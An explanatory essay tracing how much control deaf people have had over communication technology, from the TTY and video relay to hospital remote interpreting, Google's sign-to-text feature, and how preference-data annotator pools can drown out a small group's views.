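Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but for almost ninety years most deaf people had no practical way to use it. Most of the gadgets that inventors offered required the deaf person to use a code. Lang (1997), in *Technology and Society*, explains that the gadgets mainly suited deaf people with intelligible speech, and that conversations often turned into a game of twenty questions.

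*A Chance Encounter*, the opening chapter of Harry Lang's history *A Phone of Our Own*, describes how three deaf men found something better. One of them, Robert Weitbrecht, was a physicist at the Stanford Research Institute and an amateur radio operator. In 1950 he got a used teletypewriter, a machine newspapers and telephone companies used to exchange text, and adapted it to type to other amateurs by radio. By 1964 he also had one running over a private telephone line.

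That April, James Marsters, an orthodontist, flew a plane from Pasadena to meet Weitbrecht. Marsters had been looking for a usable telephone for more than twenty years. He had once struggled for years to get the phone company's permission for a device that let him speak into the telephone while lip-reading a hearing helper, who repeated the other person's words. After seeing the machine, he wrote to suggest a national network of teletypewriters that deaf people could use over regular phone lines. Andrew Saks, an engineer who managed his own investments, joined them and brought money and business experience.

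Weitbrecht designed an acoustic coupler, an early kind of modem. It turned the electrical signals from a user's typing machine into tones, which entered the telephone through a handset resting in a cradle. A coupler at the other end turned the tones back into signals, and the other person's machine printed the words. Marsters used a coupler in May 1964 for the first TTY call between two deaf people, according to RIT Archive Collections' *Robert H. Weitbrecht James C. Marsters TTY modem collection*.

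### How the machines spread

Most deaf people did not want a TTY at first. The early machines cost several hundred dollars, weighed between 75 and 200 pounds, and were noisy and slow. *A New Civil Right*, a history by a former staff member of the National Center for Law and the Deaf, adds that many people were used to living without a telephone and weren't sure they needed one. There was also hardly anyone to call. The country had 18 working TTYs in 1966 and 27,000 by February 1977. Someone could sensibly have turned down a TTY in 1966 and bought one ten years later, even if what they wanted from a telephone hadn't changed.

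AT&T, which then had a near-monopoly on American telephone service, also slowed the spread. It banned customers from connecting equipment it had not supplied, arguing that it needed complete control to maintain the network. Many telephone companies smashed their old teletypewriters so nobody could use them to compete. AT&T encouraged deaf customers to use its data service for businesses instead, but refused to lower the price. In June 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, struck down the ban on outside equipment. A maker of mobile radio equipment had brought the complaint, but deaf people benefited because AT&T then began donating its surplus teletypewriters.

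The machines often arrived dirty and broken. H. Latham Breunig and Jess Smith, two men from national organizations for deaf people, set up a network of hundreds of volunteers to collect, repair and deliver them. The network became Teletypewriters for the Deaf, Inc., with its office and shipping department in two of Breunig's bedrooms. Membership rose from 474 in 1970 to 4,980 in 1975. I. Lee Brody, who ran a similar group in New York and New Jersey, rented an eighteen-wheel truck to fetch discarded machines from Manhattan. Thousands of retired AT&T workers helped with repairs, although Lang notes that the company did not offer deaf customers a TTY until 1976.

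Owners also persuaded others by describing how the machines had helped them. One woman had a heart attack while home alone and used her TTY to reach an interpreter, who phoned her daughter in time to save her life. By the end of 1972 about 2,500 machines were in use.

Cost still kept many people from using text telephones. A typed call took three to four times as long as a spoken one, so long-distance bills could reach several hundred dollars a month. In 1976 deaf customers in Pittsburgh, Denver and elsewhere protested against the higher rates and against having to pay for operator services they couldn't use. The National Center for Law and the Deaf petitioned the FCC the following year, estimating that at least half of all potential users could not afford a TTY and its running costs. The number of machines is therefore too low an estimate of how many people wanted one.

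Some regulators helped deaf people while misjudging what they wanted. In December 1977, Connecticut regulators ordered a 75% cut in long-distance charges for TTY calls. They reasoned that the discount would be affordable because deaf people would call mostly out of necessity rather than for convenience. But deaf customers had campaigned to use the telephone as freely as everyone else.

The TTY was deaf-led from the start, but it suited some deaf people better than others. Its three inventors were professionals who could lip-read, and Weitbrecht had spent little time among other deaf people. Marsters's letter had proposed a network for deaf people "who can afford one." Users had to type in English, which took longer for people whose main language was ASL and made their calls more expensive.

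### Video relay: the caller chooses the screen

Two TTY owners could type to each other, but neither could call a hearing person who had no machine. Relay services solved this with an operator who read the typed words aloud and typed the spoken reply. Interstate use of this text service has fallen from 30.3 million minutes in 2002 to a projected 658,000 for 2025–26, according to the FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2025). The agency proposed to stop requiring states to provide the service, but acknowledged that some people still rely on TTYs.

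Many users moved to internet services, including video relay, which the FCC authorized in March 2000. In a typical call, as described in a 2026 FCC notice, the deaf caller signs to an interpreter over a video link, and the interpreter speaks the message to the hearing person by telephone and then signs the reply. Callers can use their main language instead of typing in English, and they can change providers without losing their telephone number.

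Telephone and internet calling companies pay into a fund that covers the service. For the year beginning July 2026, an FCC order set payments to providers at $4.35 to $8.61 a minute, depending on how many minutes they handle, so the fund pays roughly $44 to $86 for a ten-minute call. The fund needs $1.56 billion that year for all relay services, including captioned telephones.

The FCC's 2025 notice describes growth in video relay as "mostly stable" over a decade in which FaceTime and Zoom became common. Deaf people can use those apps to sign directly to each other, but they still need an interpreter to call a hearing person who doesn't sign. But minutes are an imperfect measure of demand because providers earn money for each one. The agency found widespread fraud, including schemes to generate illegitimate minutes, before it tightened its rules between 2011 and 2013.

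### Video remote interpreting: the hospital chooses the screen

In video remote interpreting, the deaf patient and the doctor are in the same room and the interpreter appears on a screen. The interpreter does much the same work as in video relay, but the decision to use a screen is usually the hospital's. Health care providers have adopted the technology rapidly, though researchers have published little about how satisfied patients are, according to *Video Remote Interpreting Technology in Healthcare*. In 2022 Stamford Hospital in Connecticut had 30 video interpreting machines and a contract for in-person interpreters (Connecticut Public, *Interpreter Shortage Challenges Appropriate Medical Care For Deaf Patients*, 2022).

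Video interpreting can provide hospitals with an interpreter promptly in an emergency and costs less than bringing one in, according to *Healthcare providers and deaf patients interpreting preferences*. The paper also found problems with poor connections and equipment that was hard to maneuver. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals lack sign language interpreters in ER* adds complaints about small screens and nurses who had little practice setting up the equipment.

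Two deaf men in Rockland County, New York, described remote interpreting in News 12 Westchester's *Deaf community advocates raise concerns about virtual interpreters in healthcare* (2026). Robert Russell said it made him feel excluded and a bit angry. Sean Gerlis recalled being in pain in an emergency room while several people talked over one another and the remote interpreter couldn't tell who was speaking. He wanted staff to first ask patients what works best for them. One hospital network said it had changed its procedure to let people request an in-person interpreter, and that some of its hospitals used video when a patient needed help before the interpreter arrived.

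Errors in video interpreting can be serious. A deaf man in Tennessee alleged that a hospital had offered him ineffective virtual interpreters, and that he did not understand why he had been admitted, how doctors planned to treat him or what to do after he went home. The hospital's owner, Covenant Health, settled with the US Department of Justice (Insurance Journal, 2022).

The National Association of the Deaf (NAD) has set conditions for video remote interpreting. Its joint statement with Deaf Seniors of America, *Minimum Standards for Video Remote Interpreting Services in Medical Settings*, warns that failing to obtain qualified interpreters endangers patients and raises medical costs.

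The federal government has also acted on complaints about how hospitals and other providers treat deaf patients. In February 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced an agreement with a Delaware health system after a deaf person complained about communication. In April HHS resolved two more complaints that providers had denied deaf patients effective communication. In September HHS reached an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the care of a deaf patient in its emergency department.

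In November the Equal Rights Center sued three telehealth providers, alleging that they had failed to provide ASL interpreting and live captions, according to The Hearing Review's *Civil Rights Group Sues Three Telehealth Providers* (2026). In a video appointment the interpreter would normally be on a screen too, so the lawsuit is a demand for remote interpreting.

These cases don't show how often remote interpreting fails. Relay providers must log complaints about violations of federal standards and summarize them for the FCC each year, but the number of complaints would not be comparable with the number of lawsuits and federal investigations involving hospitals.

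### What differs between the cases

| | Text telephone | Video relay | Video remote interpreting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to use it | Deaf caller | Deaf caller | Usually the hospital |
| Can the deaf person refuse? | Yes, by not buying one | Yes, or change provider | Can ask for an in-person interpreter, but may not get one |
| Who pays | Mostly the deaf owner | A fund supported by phone companies | The hospital |
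| Likely alternative | No call, or a hearing helper | A typed relay call or a hearing helper | An in-person interpreter, or none |
| Likely cost of an error | Often a retyped line | Often a repeated sentence, but more in an urgent call | Possibly a misunderstood diagnosis or treatment |

What deaf people would have without a technology probably matters as much as the right to decide. The TTY and video relay let deaf people make calls that they could not otherwise make on their own. Remote interpreting also helps a patient who would otherwise have no interpreter, but it is a loss for a patient who would otherwise have one in the room. Deaf organizations fear that signing avatars will replace human interpreters in the same way.

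Who pays also affects the choice. A hospital that pays for interpreting saves money by using an interpreter on a screen, while the patient bears most of the risk if this fails. The Affordable Care Act requires hospitals to give "primary consideration" to a patient's preference, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but this is weaker than a right to refuse the screen. In video relay, neither the caller nor the hearing person saves money by accepting a worse interpreter.

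### Did the accepted tools simply work better?

A simpler explanation is that deaf people accept tools that work and reject those that don't, regardless of who controls them. Much of the evidence fits. Deaf people controlled the TTY, yet most refused the early models. Later users largely gave up text relay as internet services improved. The complaints about hospital screens are often technical. Interpreting is also harder in an emergency room than on a phone call, because several people may be speaking and the patient may be unable to sit up and face the camera.

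*Healthcare Providers' and Deaf Patients' Perceptions Toward Video Remote Interpreting* (Yabe, 2021), a survey and interview study, also supports this explanation. It found that both deaf patients and health care professionals preferred in-person interpreting for critical care. The professionals had no reason to resent the screen as an imposition, so their preference suggests that in-person interpreting works better in such cases.

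Quality only partly explains which technologies deaf people adopted. The TTY spread even though it was slow, unreliable and expensive, because its users compared it with having no telephone. Sign-language gloves also worked badly, but they were meant for conversations in which many deaf people could already type or write.

Control over who provides the interpreting can also affect its quality. A relay caller who keeps getting poor interpreting can move to another company, which then earns the money for her calls. A hospital patient can't choose the video interpreting company, and the hospital staff who choose it may not know enough ASL to notice poor interpreting. Even so, a free choice would not have helped the man in Tennessee if he couldn't understand the only interpreter available.

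The comparison shows that deaf communities don't reject technology as such, or even interpreters on screens. It can't establish how much control matters on its own, because the hospital cases also differ from phone calls in the setting, the alternative and the consequences of a mistake. A better test would keep the setting and equipment the same and vary only who decides whether to use video. A hospital with both in-person and video interpreters could let some patients choose and assign the others to one or the other. Among patients who used video, it could then compare those who chose it with those assigned to it on how well they understood their treatment and whether they would use video again.

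## Google's sign-to-text feature on phones

Deaf people decide when to sign to their own phones, much as they decide when to place a video relay call. On August 12, 2026, Google announced a feature for its new Pixel 11 phones that turns ASL into written English, using a model called SL2T ("sign-language-to-text"). Signers can use it wherever they would otherwise type, for instance to search the web, write a message or ask Google's chatbot, Gemini, a question. In December, Google extended it to some other Pixel, Samsung and Motorola phones (Schenck, 2026, *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter*). The feature costs nothing extra, but it needs software that only a handful of new phones can run.

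### How SL2T works

The signer faces the phone's front camera and signs, with one hand if she is holding the phone in the other. Software on the phone tracks the positions of points on her face, hands, arms and torso. The phone sends only these coordinates to Google's servers. SL2T converts them into English, which appears while she is still signing.

Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, presents this design as a way to protect privacy, because the phone can discard the video at once. Google doesn't receive a picture of the signer or her home, but it does receive coordinates from which SL2T can work out what she signed. Before the launch, *Google's Gboard may have a huge sign language feature in the works* (Diaz, 2026) described app text promising that Google would delete the coordinates as well. Using only coordinates also limits accuracy, because if the phone puts a fingertip in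 the wrong place, SL2T has no image from which to correct it.

Because SL2T doesn't use glosses, Google didn't have to define a list of signs in advance, and the model can learn from facial expressions and the use of space. Google trained it on more than 100,000 hours of data from over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it ASL. For comparison, YouTube-ASL, a large collection of web videos, has 984 hours, according to *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026). In Google's experiments, training on many sign languages together worked better than training on one.

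Google did not say in its announcement where most of the recordings came from or how many of the signers were deaf, though it did say that their proficiency varied. Linguists at Gallaudet University have advised developers not to train on new signers or hearing interpreters. That advice is easy to defend for an avatar, which has to produce good signing, but less so for a system that only has to understand it. Many deaf people learned to sign late, and a model trained only on lifelong signers might misread them. Error rates for different groups of signers would help show whether the advice suits such systems.

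### What a score of 70 means

Google tested SL2T on FLEURS-ASL, a benchmark it had released in 2024. Certified deaf interpreters had translated English sentences into ASL, and SL2T had to translate their signing back into English. Google had not trained the model on the benchmark's examples. SL2T scored 70 on a measure called BLEURT, the highest score anyone had reported.

BLEURT, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, is a model that scores how well a translation conveys the meaning of a reference sentence. They started from a language model and trained it first on pairs of original and altered sentences, then on machine translations that people had rated. The last step reduced the squared difference between the model's score and the human rating. BLEURT can therefore give a high score to a correct paraphrase, which BLEU, the word-matching measure, often can't.

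Like a reward model, BLEURT depends on the people whose ratings it was trained on. They rated text translated between spoken languages, so no signer's opinion of a sign language translation went into the score. BLEURT also compares only the two English sentences, without access to the signing.

A score of 70 doesn't mean that 70% of the translations are correct. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* reports a BLEURT score of 24.62 for GPT-5, without any special training for the task, on How2Sign, another ASL benchmark. GPT-5's BLEU-4 score was only 0.10, so its output matched almost none of the reference wording. Evidently, English that has little to do with the signing can still score some points on BLEURT. Uni-Sign, a system built for sign languages, had a BLEURT score of 49.40 on the same benchmark. The two benchmarks differ, so these figures are only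 a rough guide to the scale.

When Google released FLEURS-ASL, the human baseline for single sentences was 64.6, which is lower than SL2T's score. The two results may not cover the same part of the benchmark, and they don't show that SL2T understands ASL better than people do. A person who understands the signing perfectly can lose points by wording the translation differently from the original English. A model trained on a lot of English text may be better at predicting that wording.

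Researchers could check how much SL2T relies on such guessing by masking the signer's hands, as Ranum and colleagues did with other models. Guessing probably helps less on FLEURS-ASL, which covers subjects from rugby to income tax, than on PHOENIX's weather forecasts.

### The mistakes Google published

Google published five of the benchmark's sentences with SL2T's translations and listed the kinds of error that remain. Most of the output is accurate and reads well. SL2T translated a long sentence about federal and local income tax, for example, without losing anything important. Three phrases from two other sentences went wrong:

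| English original | SL2T's translation | Source of the error, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| "bird of prey" | "eats grey" | Rapid fingerspelling |
| "with claws like the Velociraptor" | "like a velociraptor" | A classifier that depicted the claws |
| "kicked off at 10:00am" | "start at 10 a.m." | No context to show the tense |

A signer who reads English easily would notice "eats grey" at once. She might not notice that the claws are missing, because the sentence makes sense without them. The tense error matters little in a sentence about a past tournament, but in a text message it could make a report of yesterday's match read like an invitation to the next one. A person who saw only the signed sentence might also have guessed the tense wrong, because ASL verbs don't change form for the past and signers often establish the time once and don't repeat it.

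The signer has to catch these errors before she sends the text. Deaf people who read English well can do this, but they could already type without much difficulty. Those who find written English hard have more to gain from signing but are less able to check the phone's English. Translating the text back into ASL would let them check it in their own language. Google DeepMind says it is working on generating signing, which could eventually make this possible, although a mistake in the second translation might hide a mistake in the first.

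### A way for signers to dictate

Google describes sign-to-text as the signing equivalent of voice dictation, and its researchers had approached the problem this way for several years. Starner, Sepah and colleagues (2023), in *american sign language fingerspelling recognition*, started from the difficulty deaf people have with voice search and spoken commands. Hassan, Glasser and colleagues, in *Tap to Sign*, studied ASL for entering text on smartphones. They thought fingerspelling recognition was worth pursuing for users who would practice with it, or as part of a more general signing system.

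*FSboard* (2024) recruited 147 deaf signers through the Deaf Professional Arts Network and paid them to fingerspell phrases with one hand in front of a phone camera, collecting more than three million characters. Earlier research had suggested that some deaf signers might find fingerspelling faster or more convenient than a phone keyboard.

A sign-language glove makes the deaf person do the work so that a hearing person can listen. Dictation benefits the signer directly, and there may be no hearing person involved. She wears no device, normally sees the text before sending it, and can delete it and go back to typing. This is also close to what deaf people had asked for. Participants in the US survey by Tran and colleagues were far more comfortable with a phone app than with gloves. Many of the deaf chatbot users surveyed by Huffman and colleagues wanted to sign to the chatbot, which SL2T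 now lets them do with Gemini.

The same technology could have become an automated interpreting product. When Google previewed SignGemma, an earlier ASL model, it invited deaf people, accessibility researchers, and translation and interpreting companies to try it. MultiLingual's *Google Unveils On-Device Sign Language Model for Translators and LSPs* suggested that these companies might use it to interpret live chats automatically.

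SL2T also works in face-to-face conversation. Live Transcribe, an app that captions speech, now lets a deaf person sign her side and read the other person's. *The Pixel 11 Pro Fold can turn sign language into text* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that on the folding version of the Pixel 11, the English also appears on the outer screen, where the other person can read it. *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* (Yuan, 2026), Google's instructions for users, describes the same setup.

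The two functions address the objection that gloves worked in only one direction, although the deaf person still receives the reply in English. They also make errors harder to catch in time, since the other person may read a mistake before the signer can correct it.

By December, Schenck was recommending the feature to people who don't sign. The article suggested that even readers who knew no ASL users could now treat their phone as an "on-demand ASL interpreter". A hearing person can thus use a deaf person's dictation tool for translation without any change to the software. The hearing person then holds the phone and decides when to use it, and the signer may not see the text attributed to her.

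### What deaf people contributed and what they controlled

Google DeepMind credits the idea to Sam Sepah, a deaf employee. It also says that deaf partners helped collect data, deaf people took part in user studies, and deaf experts helped assess the technology's likely effects. The common complaint about gloves, that engineers chose the product before asking any deaf person, therefore doesn't apply to SL2T.

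Sepah is a senior research program manager at Google and chairs the World Federation of the Deaf's taskforce on AI, according to RIT's *NTID Foundation Board*. Someone in both roles can bring deaf organizations' concerns into the company. But the federation may find it harder to judge Google's products independently, or to persuade others that it has, while a Google employee leads its work on AI.

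Google also set up an AI Sign Language Advisory Committee of deaf organizations and subject experts. The company and the committee wrote an impact report on what the first release can do and where it falls short. Google plans to continue this approach for all major sign language releases. It is unclear whether a release on new brands of phone, like the one in December, would count as major.

Google DeepMind calls the arrangement "participatory governance" and writes that deaf communities "directly influence our development priorities". Influence is less than control, though, and the company did not say that the committee could delay or stop a release, so there is no reason to think that it could have stopped this one. Google established the committee but, in its announcement, did not name the members or explain who chose them. If the company chose them itself, it may have favored people who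 already liked the project, even unintentionally.

The committee may still have had leverage. A company that promises a jointly written report needs its partners to sign it, and a public refusal would have embarrassed the company. Members may also have been able to press for changes before the launch, when an outside critic would not have known what to ask for.

Deaf people had some say in what Google built and how it was assessed. A deaf employee had the idea for SL2T and deaf experts helped to assess its effects, but Google owns the model and controls its release.

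*BSL Is Not for Sale* (Hickman, Hagerty and Powell, 2025) proposes a stronger arrangement for British public bodies, with independent oversight of sign language AI and deaf people in the majority. The report also found that deaf linguists and BSL users test finished systems more often than they help design them, according to About Access' *Call for Deaf-led approach to sign language AI procurement*. Google's account of SL2T compares well with that pattern, but a committee that Google set up and that writes reports with the company can't provide independent oversight.

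### Whether "low-stakes" binds anyone

The headline of Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*, quotes a restriction on the feature. The restriction is sensible and resembles the conditions that deaf organizations have set for avatars. But, as Shaul has warned, a user can't always tell in advance which conversations are low-stakes.

A warning to users also doesn't oblige a hospital or an employer to do anything. Hickman and colleagues direct their recommendations at public procurement, but with sign-to-text a public body has nothing to buy. A receptionist can ask a deaf patient to use the feature on her own phone without needing a purchasing department's approval. The patient can refuse, but refusing doesn't get her an interpreter.

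Existing law may protect her better than the warning does. American hospitals must already communicate effectively with deaf patients, whatever technology they use. Emily M. Bender, a linguist who co-wrote the letter about SignAloud, makes a related argument in a discussion that Gallaudet University summarizes. She proposes thinking of AI as automation, because many existing legal and ethical systems can then guide its use.

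Institutions can also set their own rules. Syracuse University offers another company's AI service, Sign-Speak, because interpreters are scarce in the city and most bookings need about two weeks' notice. According to the university's *Sign-Speak Interpreting Service*, the service is a supplement for everyday conversations, and the existing requirements for live interpreting at events still apply. Students can use Sign-Speak when they have no time to book an interpreter, such as when they meet a new friend or decide at the last minute to attend an event.

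In August 2025, an industry taskforce and the Coalition for Sign Language Equity in Technology released the first part of a toolkit that organizations without such rules can use to judge AI interpreting, according to Slator's *AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit*. The toolkit can help an organization that wants to choose carefully, but it can't restrain one that mainly wants to save money. The Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting had already concluded in 2024 that automated interpreting needs regulation.

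### Early reactions and evidence of use

According to Google DeepMind, testers found signing "faster, more natural, and more delightful than typing in English". This is plausible for people whose main language is ASL. But the company did not report in its announcement how many people tested the feature, how fast they typed, or how long they spent correcting the output. The testers may also have been more comfortable with new technology than most deaf people are.

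Some of the launch coverage added little to these claims. Engadget's *DeepMind's newest model allows Pixel 11 devices to transcribe sign language* quoted only DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts SL2T, an AI model that's designed to understand sign language* (2026) said "solid data" backed the performance claims and cited the BLEURT score as evidence, without explaining what BLEURT measures.

In September a Reddit video showed someone using the feature outside Google's own demonstrations. The phone kept up with continuous signing, and English phrases appeared in Gboard, Google's keyboard app. Android Authority's *Pixel 11's sign language translation feature looks seriously useful in real-world demo* (2026) was enthusiastic. For readers wondering why anyone would sign to a phone instead of typing, it pointed out that many deaf people mainly use a sign language.

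The video is evidence that the feature works for at least one person in ordinary conditions. A single clip can't show how often it fails, and viewers who don't know ASL can't tell whether the English matches the signing. For stronger evidence, a study could follow deaf owners for several months and count the errors they send without noticing, with separate results for people who read English easily and people who don't. It could also record how often someone asks them to use the phone in place of an interpreter.

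*Episode 17* (Miller and Stockton, 2026), a podcast episode by two accessibility consultants, has Google's announcement as one of its three topics. In their summary, they mention the value of lived experience and the possibility that only large companies can tackle some accessibility problems at scale. The second point is a serious argument in Google's favor, because few deaf-led organizations could assemble 100,000 hours of training data or get a feature onto phones from three manufacturers. Shaul's employer, GoSign.AI, is a deaf-owned company that collects sign language data for training AI models. A company like that can influence what a model learns, but Google decides which phones get the feature and what it is for.

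## Who rates model outputs, and how a small group's preferences are lost

Google asked deaf people to help with SL2T because it was meant for them. With a general-purpose chatbot, it is less obvious whom to ask. It answers deaf users, but it also advises the receptionists, teachers and doctors who deal with deaf people. The annotators whose choices train it may know little about deaf people or their dealings with others.

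### The InstructGPT contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data company. Applicants took a screening test in which they ranked model outputs and flagged sensitive text. The researchers did the same tasks and looked for applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They couldn't legally hire people by demographic group, so they also asked applicants which cultural groups they felt able to spot sensitive speech about.

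Nineteen contractors later answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each. The survey covered gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education but not disability or sign languages, so it can't show whether any contractor was deaf. A contractor pool this small can easily miss a minority altogether. If a developer picks 40 people at random, there is a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 2% of the population.

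Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model reflected the contractors' preferences and their own, because they wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions in a chat room. The researchers did not claim to have aligned it with human values in general. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, so they influenced which tasks the model learned to do well. Those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, and they didn't represent all users, let alone everyone affected by language models.

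The instructions for evaluating the finished models also favored the person asking the question. In borderline cases, contractors were told to choose the output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. A contractor judging advice to a clinic's receptionist would therefore imagine being the receptionist, not the deaf patient. The instructions also told contractors to consider harm to others, but a contractor who had never needed an interpreter might not see offering a pen and paper as harmful.

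Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor label each comparison, so most of the data couldn't show where contractors disagreed. The researchers suggested that developers might give more weight to annotators from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

### What developers and researchers record about annotators

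For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used the online research platform Prolific to recruit a much broader pool of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a sliding scale. The team linked every rating to the rater's profile, including age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and English proficiency. The standard questions did not cover disability or sign language use, although participants could mention either when describing themselves. Everyone had to read and write in English, which probably kept some signers away.

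Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test how much the choice of annotators matters. They had randomly drawn groups each pick one model for everybody, then checked how well it suited other participants. Models picked by groups of 100 white Americans suited the American sample better on average than models picked by representative groups of 100, but they suited non-white participants less well. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the white groups.

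Outsiders know less about the professional annotators behind commercial models. Lambert lists as open questions who they are and how their workplaces affect their judgments. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no figure for how much preference data Google used for its early Gemini models and no details of how the company screened or trained annotators. Google said it considered diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in some data work, but did not say whether this included preference data.

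Researchers often leave out such details too. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology published from 2018 to 2025. They extracted these details with an AI model, which matched their hand-checked labels about 80% of the time. The papers reported how annotators were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, but reported annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and their training for 18.7%. For subjective tasks, Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend reporting annotators' relevant background, and their examples include age, gender, nationality and political orientation but not disability.

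A few studies record whether participants are disabled. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), a small study of annotation for AI alignment, nine of the 30 participants were disabled. In a survey on household robots for *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), 5.74% of respondents reported a disability. The researchers called this limited representation and suggested surveying disabled people separately, since they might benefit most from such robots. Neither figure separates deaf signers from people with other disabilities, such as wheelchair users.

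There are good reasons to be careful about asking raters for demographic information. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), a website where the public compares chatbots, collects none, to protect privacy and make it easy to take part. As a result, its operators can't correct for groups that are missing or too small. Users also know that their prompts may become public, so they rarely ask about health care or law, where deaf people have been especially concerned about errors.

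Researchers can use screening questions to find people with particular experiences. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) did this on Prolific to recruit people with and without personal experience of immigration and other subjects. The screening results matched what participants later said about themselves in 97 of 104 cases. The study did not recruit deaf people as a group, but a developer could try the same approach with sign language users.

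### Written rules and AI graders

Developers can rely less on annotators' opinions by giving them rules. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked 3,603 annotators in five countries for their own preferences, but noted that preference datasets often have people apply an external rubric instead. If a rubric rewards advice that is quick and cheap to follow, an annotator may have to choose the response suggesting pen and paper over the one suggesting an interpreter, whatever she thinks a deaf patient needs. The assumption about the patient then comes from whoever wrote the rubric. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, but Lambert points out that outsiders don't know exactly how it affects data collection.

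An AI grader, a language model that decides which answer is better, also takes the annotator's place. It reads the answers and usually some written rules. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this gives control to the grader and the people who write its prompt. When the rules don't cover a case, the grader relies on what it learned in training, which may include the choices of earlier annotators.

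Developers can also fit an AI grader to a particular set of judgments. *JudgeProfile* (2026) did this with 21 graders on 17 datasets, adjusting how much each grader relied on different attributes of an answer. Depending on the dataset, the target labels reflected human preferences, another model's judgments or verifiable answers. A grader fitted to the ratings of a general pool of annotators can keep applying that pool's assumptions after the annotators stop rating.

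Without such fitting, an AI grader's ratings may reflect little of what a particular group wants. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one leader from each of three organizations rated AI-generated images of their community. The organizations serve people with vision impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people of short stature in the United States. The researchers compared each leader's ratings with an AI grader's on a scale where 1 means the same ranking, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse ranking. The results were −0.05, −0.06 and 0.00. The grader was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

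Rules can also help a minority. If a deaf organization persuaded a developer to add "ask the deaf person what she prefers" to a specification, annotators and AI graders would have to apply it to every relevant answer. A few deaf annotators in a large pool can't have that effect.

### How pooling dilutes a preference

Suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot how staff should communicate with deaf patients. Output A recommends a remote interpreter on a screen for every appointment, and output B recommends asking each patient first. Deaf patients make up 2% of the annotators and choose A 10% of the time, while the other annotators choose it 70% of the time. These numbers are invented, but studies have found differences between insiders' and outsiders' judgments.

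The share of all annotators who choose A is:

0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.688

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two reward scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A. Here the gap is ln(0.688/0.312), or about 0.79.

| Who judges the two outputs | Share choosing A | Reward gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other annotators | 70% | 0.85 |
| A pool with 2% affected users | 68.8% | 0.79 |
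| A pool with one-third affected users | 50% | 0 |
| Only the affected users | 10% | −2.20 |

Including the deaf patients lowers the gap by only 0.06, so the reward model still scores the screen higher. The two options would tie only if deaf patients made up a third of the pool (0.10p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.50, where p is their share). Collecting more comparisons from the same pool would make the 68.8% estimate more precise, but wouldn't bring it any closer to what deaf patients want.

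Some common ways of cleaning data make the dilution worse. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A wins about 77% of the time and the gap grows to 1.20. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found 48 that used a simple majority vote to settle disagreements and nine that left out disputed items. These datasets contain labels for text rather than comparisons of chatbot answers, but a majority vote removes minority views from both in the same way.

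In the example, the developer assigns questions at random. If it instead sent every question about deaf patients to its deaf annotators, they could supply all the judgments on that subject while remaining 2% of the pool. The important number is how many affected users judge the questions that concern them. A developer can direct questions to deaf annotators only if it knows who they are and which questions affect them.

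### Oversampling and weighting

Oversampling means recruiting more members of a group than would match its share of the population. A pool of 1,000 annotators would have 20 deaf patients and 980 other people. The developer would need 490 deaf patients to reach a tie. Recruiting that many could be difficult, given how few people answered the global survey by Atwell and colleagues.

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) simulated how a minority's share of the preference data affects how well a model serves that minority. Their model completed film reviews for a majority that wanted short text and a minority that mainly wanted positive text. They built a reward model for each group and trained the language model to serve whichever group was worse off. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, the reviews scored 0.590 on the minority's own measure. At 20%, they scored 0.673,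 still well below the 0.808 achieved when training used both groups' true preferences. In a second test, with mathematics problems, the minority's score fell from 0.239 to 0.137 as its share rose from 1% to 5%, then reached 0.317 at 15%. More minority data therefore helped overall, but not reliably. The tests also represented the minority with a formula, not with real people who might disagree.

Weighting keeps the same annotators but counts some of them more heavily. For 20 deaf patients among 1,000 annotators to produce a tie, each of their choices would have to count 24.5 times as much as anyone else's. A standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. The result here is 166, so the estimate would be about as precise as one from 166 equally weighted people. The data can't show whether 24.5 is the right weight, so the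 developer has to decide how much influence the affected users should have.

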